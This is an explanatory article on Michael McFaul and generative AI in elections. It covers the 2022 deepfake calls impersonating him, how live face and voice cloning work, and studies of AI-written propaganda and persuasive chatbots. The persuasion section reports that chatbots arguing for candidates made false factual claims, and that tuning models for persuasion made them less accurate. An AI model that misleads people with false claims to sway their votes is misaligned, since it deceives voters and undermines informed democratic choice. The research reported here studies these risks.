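# Michael McFaul on generative AI, elections and democratic debate

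## Who Michael McFaul is and what McFaul has said about AI

Michael McFaul is an American political scientist who served as United States ambassador to Russia from 2012 to 2014 and has taught at Stanford University since 1995. He studies how countries become and stop being democracies, with Russia as his main case. He is part of the discussion of generative AI (software that learns from large collections of examples to produce new text, images, audio or video on request) mostly because he reported being impersonated with it. In September 2022 he warned on Twitter that someone was making video calls with an AI-made copy of his face and voice. He called it "a new Russian weapon of war", a phrase the South China Morning Post later reprinted.

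McFaul has written about Russian propaganda and election interference for years. He has said much less about AI, and most of his writing on interference predates cheap, convincing AI video.

### Scholar, ambassador, institute director

McFaul's curriculum vitae, *Vita* (2026), lists two Stanford degrees from 1986 and an Oxford doctorate from 1991 on revolution and great-power intervention in southern Africa. He soon turned to Russia. In 1992 he worked in Moscow for the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports parties and elections abroad, and in 1994 and 1995 he hosted and produced a news programme, *Lyudi*, on Russian television. He later wrote books on Russian elections and on Russia's unfinished move to democracy. He joined the White House in 2009 as the National Security Council's senior director for Russia and Eurasia, then moved to the US embassy in Moscow.

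Back at Stanford, McFaul became director of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI) in 2015. FSI houses the Cyber Policy Center, where Stanford researchers study online platforms and elections. He also co-directed the Stanford Cyber Initiative from 2016 to 2019. Colin Kahl, a political scientist and former Pentagon policy chief, succeeded him as FSI director on 1 January 2026, according to the institute's announcement. McFaul remains a Stanford professor and a senior fellow at both FSI and the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at the university.

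McFaul now makes much of his public argument in a newsletter, *McFaul's World*. In the *Vita*, he dates the newsletter from 2024 but lists posts going back to December 2022. He wrote a column for the *Washington Post* from 2015 to 2024, and he comments on television, first for NBC News and since 2026 for MS NOW.

### The campaign in Moscow and the election of 2016

McFaul has been a target of Russian disinformation (false or misleading information spread to deceive). In *Putin needed an American enemy. He picked me*, a May 2018 *Washington Post* essay, he describes a "widespread state disinformation campaign" that claimed he wanted to overthrow Russia's government.

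In making the accusation, a hostile broadcaster could draw on McFaul's real interest in democratic change and misrepresent a scholar's opinion as an ambassador's secret mission. McFaul had long argued in public that the United States should help democratic movements in other countries, including in his 2009 book *Advancing Democracy Abroad: Why We Should and How We Can*. He had also studied outside influence on Ukraine's Orange Revolution, the 2004 protests that forced a rerun of a fraudulent presidential vote. In December 2004 he published a *Washington Post* column headed "Democracy Is Not an American Plot".

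The posting had lasting consequences for McFaul, including a ban from Russia. McFaul (2026), in *My Interview with The Wire China*, recalled that when Vladimir Putin met Donald Trump in 2018, Putin presented a list of Americans of interest to Russia that included McFaul. He then learned how Interpol and bilateral agreements work because he feared a third country might hand him over, and he says he still worries about it. His warnings therefore draw on direct experience, but he is also a party to the quarrel, which is worth remembering when he uses a phrase like "weapon of war".

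His other formative case is the American presidential election of 2016. In *Harvard’s cybersecurity guru warns that AI is ‘uniquely suited to internet-era propaganda’*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) dates a new era of influence operations to that year, beginning with Russia's campaigns against the vote. An influence operation is an organised effort, often by a state, to shape opinion in another country while hiding who is behind it.

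McFaul set out his own account of Russian methods on 28 March 2019, at the House Intelligence Committee's *Putin's Playbook* (2019) hearing. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Understanding 'Putin's Playbook'*, a summary of the testimony, he named six. Three of them reach well beyond media: money and contacts for sympathetic politicians and organisations, business deals that create leverage, and the use of soldiers, mercenaries and even assassins. The rest, with the addition of advertising, make up what people usually mean by the 2016 interference:

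- State broadcasters. Russia invested heavily in international outlets such as RT and Sputnik. This part of the effort was fairly open, since anyone could find out who owned the channels.
- Fake accounts. Russian operators created organisations, false identities and bots (automated accounts) to sway opinion on social media platforms outside Russia, particularly Western ones.
- Paid advertisements. These are missing from the institute's summary of McFaul's list, but they were part of 2016. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran many of the fake accounts, bought advertisements on Facebook while posing as American groups.
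- Hacked and leaked emails. Russian military intelligence broke into the accounts of Democratic Party bodies and of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, then released the contents through WikiLeaks and through websites of its own. McFaul's term for this method was "doxing".

None of this needed generative AI. People wrote the posts and chose the pictures. The leaked emails, the most talked-about part of the operation, were largely genuine and so, strictly speaking, hardly disinformation. The deception was about who had stolen them and why they were released when they were. An influence operation can use true material, and a ban on fakes would not have covered the leaks.

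McFaul also told the committee that many of the methods Putin uses abroad parallel those he uses inside Russia. By McFaul's account, the Kremlin had practised at home before its American campaign, and he had seen some of this himself in Moscow. His interest in manufactured politics goes back further. He reviewed Andrew Wilson's *Virtual Politics*, a book about how democracy was faked in the former Soviet states, in 2005 and again in 2007.

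### What generative AI adds

The National Endowment for Democracy (2024), an American foundation that funds democracy groups abroad, explained in a report on information manipulation that earlier AI models were good at recognising and analysing patterns in large collections of existing text, sound and pictures. Generative AI makes new material. In politics, the product that worries people most is the deepfake, which is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not.

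The word "deepfake" dates from about 2017. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), a foreign-policy research institute, still described as hypothetical the most widely discussed danger, a deepfake that smears a candidate on the eve of an election.

A recent case illustrates these terms. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, discussed it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which describes the video as Russia-linked and likely AI-generated. The video is disinformation because its makers intended to deceive, whatever tool they used. If the Russian link is real, the video is also part of an influence operation. It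 is a deepfake only if it shows a real person saying or doing something that never happened.

A disclosure rule requires whoever publishes content to tell the audience who paid for it or that AI made it. Such disclosures include the familiar "paid for by" line on American campaign advertisements and the newer labels on AI-made videos.

### The record from 2022 to 2026

These are McFaul's main dated statements and publications on AI, disinformation or propaganda since the start of 2022. Each line shows whether the item is about AI.

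- September 2022, AI. McFaul warns on Twitter that a deepfake is impersonating him on video calls.
- 20 October 2022, not AI. The International Working Group on Russian Sanctions, which McFaul coordinates, publishes a paper on extending sanctions against "Putin's propagandists".
- 5 May 2023, not AI. A column by McFaul for MSNBC carries a headline that dismisses Russia's talk of an assassination attempt as "nonsense".
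- April 2024, AI. McFaul recounts the impersonation in the Hoover Institution's report on a roundtable for European Union diplomats at Stanford.
- October 2025, AI in part. McFaul publishes the book *Autocrats vs. Democrats*, where AI figures as a field of competition between the United States and China.
- January 2026, not AI on McFaul's side. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *The Value of Alliances Across Academia and Around the World*, a podcast, McFaul describes his research plans. Kahl is the one who raises AI.
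- 31 October 2026, not AI. McFaul (2026), in *October 2026*, a newsletter, accuses Trump of "echoing a Kremlin talking point" about Ukraine's president.
- 18 November 2026, AI. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, reprints a passage of the book on technology policy.

Four of the eight lines concern AI, but they cover only one incident and one argument about China. The tweet and the Hoover account describe the same set of calls, and the November post is an excerpt from the book.

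The argument about China is the more developed of the two. McFaul wants "selective decoupling", in which the United States would cut economic ties with China where American security is at stake and keep them elsewhere. On AI, he would restrict exports of the most sophisticated chips and stop American companies from helping China make breakthroughs, especially those that strengthen its military. He admits that the export limits have already prompted Beijing to put more money into its own chip industry. He would keep some contact between American and Chinese AI researchers, and he wants democracies to build on the November 2024 meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

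He also wants Washington to give American AI companies "permissive conditions" to compete, including the makers of open models, which anyone can download and run. This is in slight tension with a fear of AI impersonation, since propagandists can also run open models without a company monitoring them.

Some of the broader claims about AI that appear alongside McFaul's name were made by his colleagues. In the Hoover report, Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, says that the ability to deceive people in this way is now widespread. On the podcast, Kahl lists AI among the technologies transforming the world and mentions "rogue super intelligence" as a possible risk. McFaul warmly praised Kahl's agenda. His own plans were to study how competition among the great powers affects other countries and to argue more in public about America's role abroad.

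AI seems to be a small part of McFaul's public writing. He lists 158 opinion pieces, including newsletter posts, between January 2022 and January 2026, and none has AI, deepfakes or disinformation in its title. The pattern seems to have continued in the twelve posts that McFaul (2026) ran in the newsletter between 23 June and 29 July, some of them with or by other people. The closest to the subject is a video about Ukrainian drones. Titles are a crude test, because a column about Russia can easily contain a paragraph on deepfakes. But McFaul published about three pieces a month over those four years, and if AI in elections had been one of his main concerns, it would probably have appeared in a title.

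Between 2016 and 2020, McFaul wrote repeatedly about protecting American elections from Russian interference. In November 2019, he wrote a column with Alex Stamos and Renée DiResta, two Stanford specialists in online manipulation, on how Russia would attack the 2020 election. In January 2020, he warned in another column of a "new wave of disinformation" during Trump's first impeachment trial. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, his columns turned mainly to weapons, sanctions and NATO. The last congressional testimony in the *Vita* is from 16 February 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT's release brought generative AI to a mass public.

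McFaul wrote most about manipulated elections before generative AI arrived. His later comments on AI deception concern wartime calls to Ukrainian officials, not election campaigns.

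## The video calls that impersonated McFaul

### Yermak, Kuleba and the Kerch bridge

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, McFaul regularly joined video calls with senior officials in Kyiv, among them Andriy Yermak, then head of the Ukrainian president's office. In September 2022, a few minutes before one such call was due to start, "Michael" appeared on screen and Yermak began talking to him. McFaul later told the Hoover Institution that they spoke for a few minutes before the caller asked about divisions within the Biden administration. This was a strange question for a former American ambassador to ask a Ukrainian. Yermak called McFaul to check and learned that he had been talking to someone else.

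The impersonator used a phone number with a Washington area code, according to *Deepfakes are Russia’s new 'weapon of war'*, an article from about a month later. McFaul published the number on Twitter with his warning. He blamed Russia in the tweet but later said he wasn't entirely sure who was behind the calls. He said the caller had appeared live to many people in the Ukrainian government, speaking Russian, and that the questions were "obviously designed to undermine Ukraine's diplomatic and war efforts", according to *Russia calling?*, an Agence France-Presse report in Briefly News.

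The impersonator tried four or five more calls and got through once, to Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's foreign minister. Kuleba told the fake McFaul that Ukraine had bombed the Kerch bridge, which links Crimea to Russia, and Russian media later broadcast the audio. If McFaul's account is right, this call must have come after the explosion on the bridge on 8 October, so someone posing as him still reached a senior minister at least a week after his public warning.

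The caller learned little, since most observers already believed that Ukraine was responsible. The recording was probably more useful than the information. The Kyiv Independent reported that a presidential adviser in Kyiv had publicly attributed the explosion to a conflict between Russia's military and its law enforcement. Russian media could now play a recording of the foreign minister contradicting that.

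The Russian state broadcaster RT described a similar video in *Ukrainian official slams Bayraktar drones in prank call* (2022). In it, Sergey Pashinsky, the head of a Ukrainian arms makers' association, thinks he is talking to McFaul. Vovan and Lexus, a Russian duo famous for prank calls, had posted the video on their Telegram channel. In another excerpt, apparently recorded before 8 October, Pashinsky says he needs only "a verbal confirmation" of American approval before plans to destroy the bridge can move forward. Defense Mirror's *Ukrainian Official Lambastes Famed Turkish Bayraktar UAV in a Prank Call* (2022) covered the same video, including Pashinsky's scorn for Turkish drones.

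Pashinsky was discussing a future attack and Kuleba a past one, so these may well be two calls. Or the Hoover report, published about a year and a half later, may have attached Kuleba's name to the wrong recording. The details of the Yermak and Kuleba calls come from McFaul's own account.

### How live imitation works

In a live face replacement, an impersonator sits in front of an ordinary camera and software changes the face before the picture reaches the video-calling program. A common method in 2022 used an autoencoder, a neural network in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The maker trains one encoder on pictures of both the impersonator and the target, but trains a separate decoder for each person. The shared encoder records what the two faces can have in common, such as head angle, expression and lighting, and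 each decoder supplies one person's features.

During the call, the software sends the impersonator's face through the encoder and then through the *target's* decoder. For every frame it has to:

1. find the face and mark points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth;
2. turn and crop the face to a standard position;
3. rebuild it with the target's features and the impersonator's expression;
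4. match the skin colour and blend the new face into the original frame.

At 25 frames a second, the program has about 40 milliseconds to complete the whole sequence for each frame. It usually leaves the impersonator's hair, neck and room unchanged, so a rough physical likeness to the target still helps. An autoencoder of this type needs hundreds or thousands of varied pictures of the target, which are easy to find for McFaul because he has been on television for years. Newer programs, trained in advance on huge numbers of faces, can work from a single photograph.

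Live voice cloning works similarly. The software cuts the impersonator's speech into very short slices, separates the sounds of the words from the character of the voice, and rebuilds the speech in the target's voice. The impersonator's accent, rhythm and choice of words mostly carry over. McFaul's impersonator spoke Russian, which McFaul knows but doesn't speak fluently. A native speaker using such software would have sounded like McFaul speaking suspiciously good Russian, unless he deliberately spoke it less well.

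The recordings needed for a voice clone were already getting shorter. In June 2022 Amazon demonstrated an Alexa feature that imitated a voice from less than a minute of audio. Amazon suggested it could read to a child in a dead grandmother's voice, and Meyer (2022) reported that horrified technologists thought it would obviously be useful to scammers.

In the month of the McFaul calls, experts told Fortune (2022) that one test for a live fake is to ask the caller to turn in full profile. This causes trouble for the software because half of the points it tracks disappear and most training pictures show the face from the front. Passing a hand across the face can cause similar trouble. Other signs are a flickering edge around the jaw, lips that move slightly ahead of the sound, and a flat or metallic voice. Such signs soon go out of date. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at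 Buffalo, said in 2025 that the obvious flaws of a few years earlier had become much harder for people to spot, according to an Associated Press story that Michigan Public ran as *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*.

### Was it a deepfake?

Fairly good evidence identifies the callers as Vovan and Lexus, whose real names are Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov. Proofpoint, a California cybersecurity firm, told Agence France-Presse with "high confidence" that the duo were the impersonators. Its analysts had already seen the phone number from McFaul's tweet in one of the duo's known campaigns. The duo also published the Pashinsky video themselves, which is close to admitting that they made that call.

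This identification makes the AI claim less certain, because Vovan and Lexus were fooling powerful people long before they could have used a deepfake. They account for most of the prank calls to national leaders since 2014 in the databases behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Playing Telephone* (2024). Proofpoint, which calls the pair "TA499", described their technique in *Don’t Answer That! Russia-Aligned TA499 Beleaguers Targets with Video Call Requests*. They write to a target from a plausible address, often posing as a Ukrainian embassy or an official's assistant, and propose a call that is easy to record. They start seriously and let the target talk. When the target asks questions, they echo the target's own replies to keep the conversation going. They turn to antics only after getting a usable statement, and then edit the recording for emphasis. They had used "extensive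 makeup" on camera, and Proofpoint saw no sign of voice modulation.

People had wrongly taken the duo's work for AI twice before. In April 2021, several European politicians said that a deepfake of Leonid Volkov, an aide to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, had tricked them. The story seems to have started with Volkov, who saw a picture of the supposed fake and wrote "Welcome to the deep-fake era". According to The Verge's *‘Deepfake’ that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters*, the duo replied that the picture came from a real video of Volkov. They said Stolyarov had played him on the calls, using makeup and careful camera angles. *The Verge* pointed out that a politician may find it less embarrassing to have been fooled by advanced technology than by two comedians.

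In June 2022, someone posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, held video calls with the mayors of several European capitals. This too looked like a deepfake at first. According to The European Conservative's *Russian Pranksters Call European Mayors*, Vovan and Lexus claimed responsibility for the calls and had used old footage of the real Klitschko, who appeared in winter clothes even though it was the middle of June.

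Journalists drew opposite conclusions from Proofpoint's research. Dark Reading's *Russian Influence Duo Targets Politicians, CEOs for Embarrassing Video Calls* stated that the pair had "likely used deepfake technology" along with heavy makeup. In SecurityWeek's *Pre-Deepfake Campaign Targets Putin Critics* (2023), the firm's researchers did not believe the pair had used deepfakes and could not confirm reports that they had, though they expected the duo to adopt the technology eventually. SecurityWeek's account fits Proofpoint's own text better. But that text doesn't mention McFaul, and the duo's 2021 denial concerned Volkov, so neither establishes what happened in September 2022.

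There is a reasonable case on McFaul's side. Proofpoint thought the duo relied on targets who did not know the person they expected to meet, but Yermak knew McFaul and still talked to the caller on video for several minutes. McFaul, who has heard himself on television many times, told Hoover that the voice "sounds exactly like me". A man in makeup would have needed great skill both to keep Yermak talking and to match McFaul's voice that closely.

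Still, these are the impressions of the people involved, and the Volkov affair showed how unreliable such impressions can be. A forensic examination of the original video might settle the question, but neither McFaul nor Proofpoint has cited one. The Hoover report describes this as possibly the first known use of AI to impersonate someone in an intelligence-gathering operation. That claim should stay tentative. Vovan and Lexus very probably impersonated McFaul, and they may have used AI to do it.

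McFaul called the weapon *Russian*, but the Russian state's role is also partly unclear. The duo deny any connection to the Kremlin. Proofpoint calls them aligned with the Russian state but does not know how much official support they get. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, treats the calls as part of the Kremlin's wider influence operations. Russian state media have broadcast the recordings.

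### Later calls, 2024 to 2026

Two years later, on 19 September 2024, someone posing as Kuleba, who had recently left his post, emailed the office of Benjamin Cardin, the chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, to ask for a Zoom call. The Kyiv Independent's *'Deepfake' caller posing as Ukraine's ex-foreign minister talks to US Senator* (2024) recounts that the caller looked and sounded like Kuleba, but pressed Cardin with politically charged questions about the coming American election and asked his opinion on firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call and told the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was an impostor using a deepfake.

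The evidence that AI was used is stronger in Cardin's case than in McFaul's. Cardin had met the real Kuleba, and Bitdefender, a security company, quotes a Senate security notice describing a live connection "consistent in appearance and sound to past encounters". The State Department's finding is also stronger evidence than a victim's guess. When the story broke, the FBI was investigating and nobody had publicly identified the caller.

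The 2025 impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, was simpler. Someone posing as him contacted at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor, using text messages, the messaging app Signal and AI-generated voicemail. An impersonator can make a voicemail in advance without live software and discard bad attempts, and nobody can interrupt it with a question. One American official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", but the State Department still warned all its embassies and consulates.

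By 2026 Vovan and Lexus had apparently made the change that Proofpoint expected. In May they called a senior adviser to Lithuania's president in the voice of Rustem Umerov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, and on 1 July they published the recording. The adviser knew Umerov personally and said he had been almost certain that the caller was Umerov, according to RazomUA's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It* (2026). The call was about Ukrainian drones straying into Baltic airspace. The duo also reached the Estonian president's national security adviser by posing as Umerov.

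Greece treated a similar call to its national security adviser, Thanos Dokos, as a hybrid attack, meaning a hostile act short of open war. The evidence that this call used voice cloning and deepfakes is thin, since it comes from the OECD's *AI-Driven Deepfake Attack Targets Greek National Security Advisor*, an AI-written summary in an incident database. In the Lithuanian case, too, the claim that AI was used comes from the man who was fooled. That claim is more believable than it was in 2021 because good voice cloning is now cheap and easy to get, but the type of evidence is the same. The pair also still use props. In a video call to the Iranian exile Reza Pahlavi, Stolyarov posed as an adviser to Germany's Chancellor Merz, wore a fake moustache and called himself Adolf.

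### Catching the caller, and what voters hear

Yermak and Cardin caught the impersonator because the questions made them suspicious, not because they spotted flaws in the picture, and they then asked someone outside the call. Security specialists describe this as checking through a second channel, which means hanging up and reaching the person on a number you already have, not one the caller supplied. The check doesn't depend on the quality of the fake, so better software doesn't weaken it. McFaul told Hoover, half joking, that his Ukrainian contacts now make this check before they talk to him.

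Checking through a second channel can fail if the impostor also controls that channel. In May 2025, someone posing as Susie Wiles, Donald Trump's chief of staff, seemed to have obtained the contacts in her personal phone. Someone with that much access might also be able to intercept a check. More often, probably, nobody makes the check, because a busy official sees a familiar face and has no reason to doubt it. Convincing voice clones make this worse by removing the small oddities that might have raised doubt.

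These cases are much weaker evidence of whether AI can deceive voters. An impersonator on a live call targets one person and adjusts to each reply, while a voter usually sees a deepfake as a finished clip in a feed. The voter has little at stake in believing the clip and no private number to call to check it, but journalists and rival campaigns are ready to examine it in public. Success with Kuleba therefore doesn't predict success with an electorate. Even on the Cardin call, which included questions about an election, the impersonator was trying to draw something out of a senator.

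Prank calls can still reach the public, and Bučiūnas (2025) argues in *From an Art Form to a Weapon* that such impersonations can affect millions of people and discredit influential figures. The fake McFaul deceived Kuleba, but when Russian media aired the audio, listeners heard Kuleba's real voice and words, though perhaps cut to suit the broadcaster. In that respect the calls resemble the stolen emails of 2016 more than a forged video of a candidate.

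## AI-made propaganda in elections: the warning and the evidence

McFaul sees propaganda as part of Russia and China's competition with democracies over how countries should be run, and he treats new media as one of several tools the two powers use. In *The New Great Power Rivalry—China, Russia, America—Explained*, his summary of *Autocrats vs. Democrats* (2025), he writes that both "seek to spread their ideas about governance". He made the same argument in a 2016 *New York Times* column, excerpted on his website, where he wrote that autocracies were "exporting their ideas and methods — even to the United States".

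### The contest of ideas

McFaul worries more about Russia's ideas than China's. In UCLA's *Autocrats vs. Democrats*, a recording of a 2026 book talk, he says he sees no sign that Xi Jinping wants to make other countries communist, as Soviet leaders did. China mostly promotes its model of economic growth under authoritarian rule. Putin promotes what McFaul calls "illiberal, populist nationalism" and has found sympathisers in Hungary, Italy, France and the United States. McFaul says the contest was mainly between states during the Cold War, but with Russia it now takes place within them. He told the audience that Putin was spreading these ideas "on your phones right now", and through the Russian Orthodox Church and soldiers.

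McFaul's book *Autocrats vs. Democrats* has a chapter on Russian disinformation. According to a reader's summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, McFaul argues that this disinformation often floods people with contradictions, rather than promoting a single story, until they doubt that anyone can know the truth. He also argues that it exploits divisions a society already has.

None of this depends on AI. In the UCLA talk, McFaul says democracies should build joint institutions for AI and critical minerals, but he doesn't connect AI to propaganda.

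Some of McFaul's other remarks count against a simple fear of propaganda. In the Hoover Institution's *They're Not Us*, a 2026 interview, he says that "propaganda works", but he is talking about Russians at home, and he adds the condition that the state controls everything. No foreign government has that control over American voters. He also told Kim (2025), in *Michael McFaul on his book “Autocrats Vs. Democrats”*, that Putin launched the full-scale invasion of Ukraine after failing to undermine its elected government with disinformation and similar methods. By McFaul's account, then, Russian propaganda worked in Russia, where the Kremlin had silenced its rivals, but failed in Ukraine, where it hadn't. Ukraine was probably an unusually resistant target, but the example should still lower expectations of what foreign propaganda can do in an American election.

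*Propaganda Reset*, a hostile review in The American Conservative, calls McFaul's book propaganda and complains that he never defines democracy or autocracy. Much of the review is polemic, but the complaint about definitions matters here because many Americans and Europeans sincerely hold nationalist views that Putin would welcome. Anyone who measures the success of Russian propaganda by how common those views are will count many people whom Russia never influenced.

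New media have also hurt autocrats. In the UCLA talk, McFaul recalls that Russians used their smartphones to film fraud in the 2011 parliamentary election and posted the videos on Facebook, Twitter and the Russian network VKontakte. By his account, the protests that followed frightened Putin far more than NATO did.

### What McFaul said at Stanford before the 2024 election

On 27 November 2023 McFaul appeared at Stanford with Senator Amy Klobuchar and then-Representative Adam Schiff. He called the coming election the most important since 1860. According to The Stanford Daily's *‘Fragile but resilient’* (2023), he told the audience about the fake video calls to Ukrainian officials and expressed alarm that foreign actors were increasingly using deepfakes to undermine American diplomacy. It was Klobuchar who connected AI with elections, when she called for limits on fake advertisements. McFaul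 did not include technology among his three causes for the crisis of democracy: stronger autocracies, disappointed hopes of democratic breakthroughs such as the Arab Spring, and populism inside democracies.

Schiff pointed out that China had used real pictures of the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol to promote its own political system.

In October 2024, days before the election, McFaul took part in two more panels. He moderated the first, on 26 October, with five scholars from his institute. Nobody mentions AI in the transcript, published as the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Global Threats Today* (2024). McFaul asked each scholar what people misunderstood about their field, what a new president should change and what Stanford should do differently, so any of them could have raised AI. Didi Kuo, who studies democracy, said the real threat to democracy came from within, from elected leaders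 who cast doubt on elections and gather power for themselves.

Two days later McFaul spoke with Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The Stanford Daily's *‘Institutions matter’* (2024) covers their discussion of Ukraine, the Middle East, China and the strength of American institutions, and mentions no AI threat to the election. McFaul did say that the United States should stop giving China technology "that's going to be used against us". He may also have talked about deepfakes, since a student newspaper's report of a long conversation leaves things out. The omission is still a hint about his priorities, and it fits the rest of what he was saying that autumn.

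AI did come up at the institute's 2026 reunion panel, led by Colin Kahl. In the summary published by CDDRL, Stanford's research centre on democracy and development, the specific danger linked to AI is bioweapons.

### Fakes meant to fool voters

AI could help a propagandist in an election by fooling voters with fakes, persuading them with easily produced text or conversation, or making them doubt real evidence. McFaul's own experience is closest to the use of fakes, which is also where fears most exceeded the evidence in 2024.

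Stanford law professor Nate Persily said on Stanford Engineering's podcast *The future of AI and democracy* that there were millions of pieces of synthetic media around the world that year, but he saw few that had any impact. One reason he gave was that a deepfake has no effect if nobody watches it.

In the best-known American case, thousands of New Hampshire voters received an automated call two days before the state's January 2024 primary, in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call and said he wanted to draw attention to the danger of such fakes. Biden wasn't on the ballot but won easily on write-in votes. The call may have kept some voters at home, but it didn't come close to changing the result.

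Reviews of the year came to similar conclusions. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections. They found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result of those elections or of the American one. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined a database of AI use in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some were satire, and in others campaigns used AI openly, for example to translate a speech. They argued that the makers of the deceptive half could have produced something equally misleading without AI at little cost. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its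 fact-checkers rated around major elections that year, though Meta has an interest in reporting a low number and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates.

Russia itself often did without AI. In October 2024 a video appeared to show an election worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. American intelligence agencies attributed it to Russian operators, who had staged it. That December, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The allegations were mainly about networks of accounts and hidden payments. In both cases the operators' main problem was distributing their material.

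AI can also help distribute propaganda, up to a point. In July 2024 the US Justice Department disrupted a Russian network of fake accounts built with AI. *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that such tools let propagandists react to divisive events quickly and on a huge scale. But more accounts do not necessarily bring more readers. Pro-China accounts have circulated videos from "Wolf News", an invented outlet with AI-made presenters. The Diplomat's *AI Propaganda and the China-US Race for Influence* (2025) cites the videos as a sign of how cheap such propaganda has become. When Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, first described them in early 2023, none had more than a few hundred views. The presenters do not impersonate anyone viewers would recognise, so "synthetic propaganda" describes the videos better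 than *The Diplomat*'s word, "deepfake".

The campaign for the November 2026 midterms brought better fakes and more open use of them. In October 2025 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video in which an AI-made Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speaks a sentence about the government shutdown. The real Schumer had said it to a reporter, but not on camera. A small label disclosed the use of AI, but a viewer who missed it would have thought the footage was real.

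The Russia-linked video accusing James Talarico in Texas a year later was closer to the old fear of a last-minute smear. It appeared two weeks before election day, so journalists and Talarico's campaign had time to answer it, though not before the earliest voters had cast their ballots. We know who probably made the video, but we can't tell from that or from the result of one race how many Texans saw it, how many believed it, or whether any of them had been planning to vote for Talarico.

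### Persuasion by article and by chatbot

Propagandists don't need fakes if ordinary arguments persuade people. In *Political Disinformation and AI*, Schneier warned in 2023 that language models could produce endless text "on any topic in any tone from any perspective". Researchers at Stanford and Georgetown had already tested whether such text would persuade anyone.

Josh Goldstein and colleagues published the experiment in 2024 as *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* Alex Stamos, a co-author, had written with McFaul about Russian interference. The researchers started with six propaganda articles that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. One argued that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had hit civilians. For each article, they gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a sentence or two stating the main claim and some unrelated propaganda articles as examples of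 style. GPT-3 then wrote new articles. In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. The table shows how many agreed with the main claim.

| What people read | Agreed with the claim | Difference from no article |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | |
| GPT-3's article | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |

GPT-3 therefore achieved about 83% of the effect of the human propagandists, a gap of 3.9 points. When a person improved the instructions and threw out the weaker articles, the gap disappeared. Any current model writes far better than GPT-3, but the experiment's other limits still apply. People read the article because it was part of the survey, and they answered straight afterwards. Most of them probably had no firm opinion on the claims beforehand, whereas opinions about a presidential candidate are much harder to change.

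*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published by Hause Lin and colleagues in December 2025, tested this with conversations instead of articles. About 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or for Trump, roughly two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of preference, around four times the effect earlier researchers had measured for American campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

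Most of the people who moved on that scale probably just became a little less hostile to the other candidate, so a shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by offering facts and evidence, and they were much less persuasive when the researchers forbade this. Some of the supposed facts were false, and the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

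*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, covering nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and more than 700 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by up to about half, and better instructions raised it by up to about a quarter. Although people often warn about personalised propaganda, tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point on average. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained.

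These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to talk about politics with a machine, and most were paid to do so. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this in *A Framework to Assess Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. In two experiments with about 10,400 people, they found chatbots roughly as persuasive as real campaign advertisements, a weaker result than Lin and colleagues'. Including the cost of getting voters' attention, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each person persuaded, against about $100 for conventional campaigning. But they thought conventional campaigning was still much easier to expand.

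A foreign government that wants to persuade people through conversation also faces the difficulty of getting them to talk to its chatbot, or to accounts it runs, for several minutes. The experiments show only what happens once people are in the conversation.

### Doubt about genuine evidence

Persily thinks the greater danger is that people will stop believing things that are true. He said on the podcast that in 2024 he saw "politicians disclaiming true stuff as being fake" more often than he saw successful deepfakes. This is the liar's dividend, the benefit a public figure gains by dismissing genuine evidence once people know that convincing fakes exist. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in the late 2010s.

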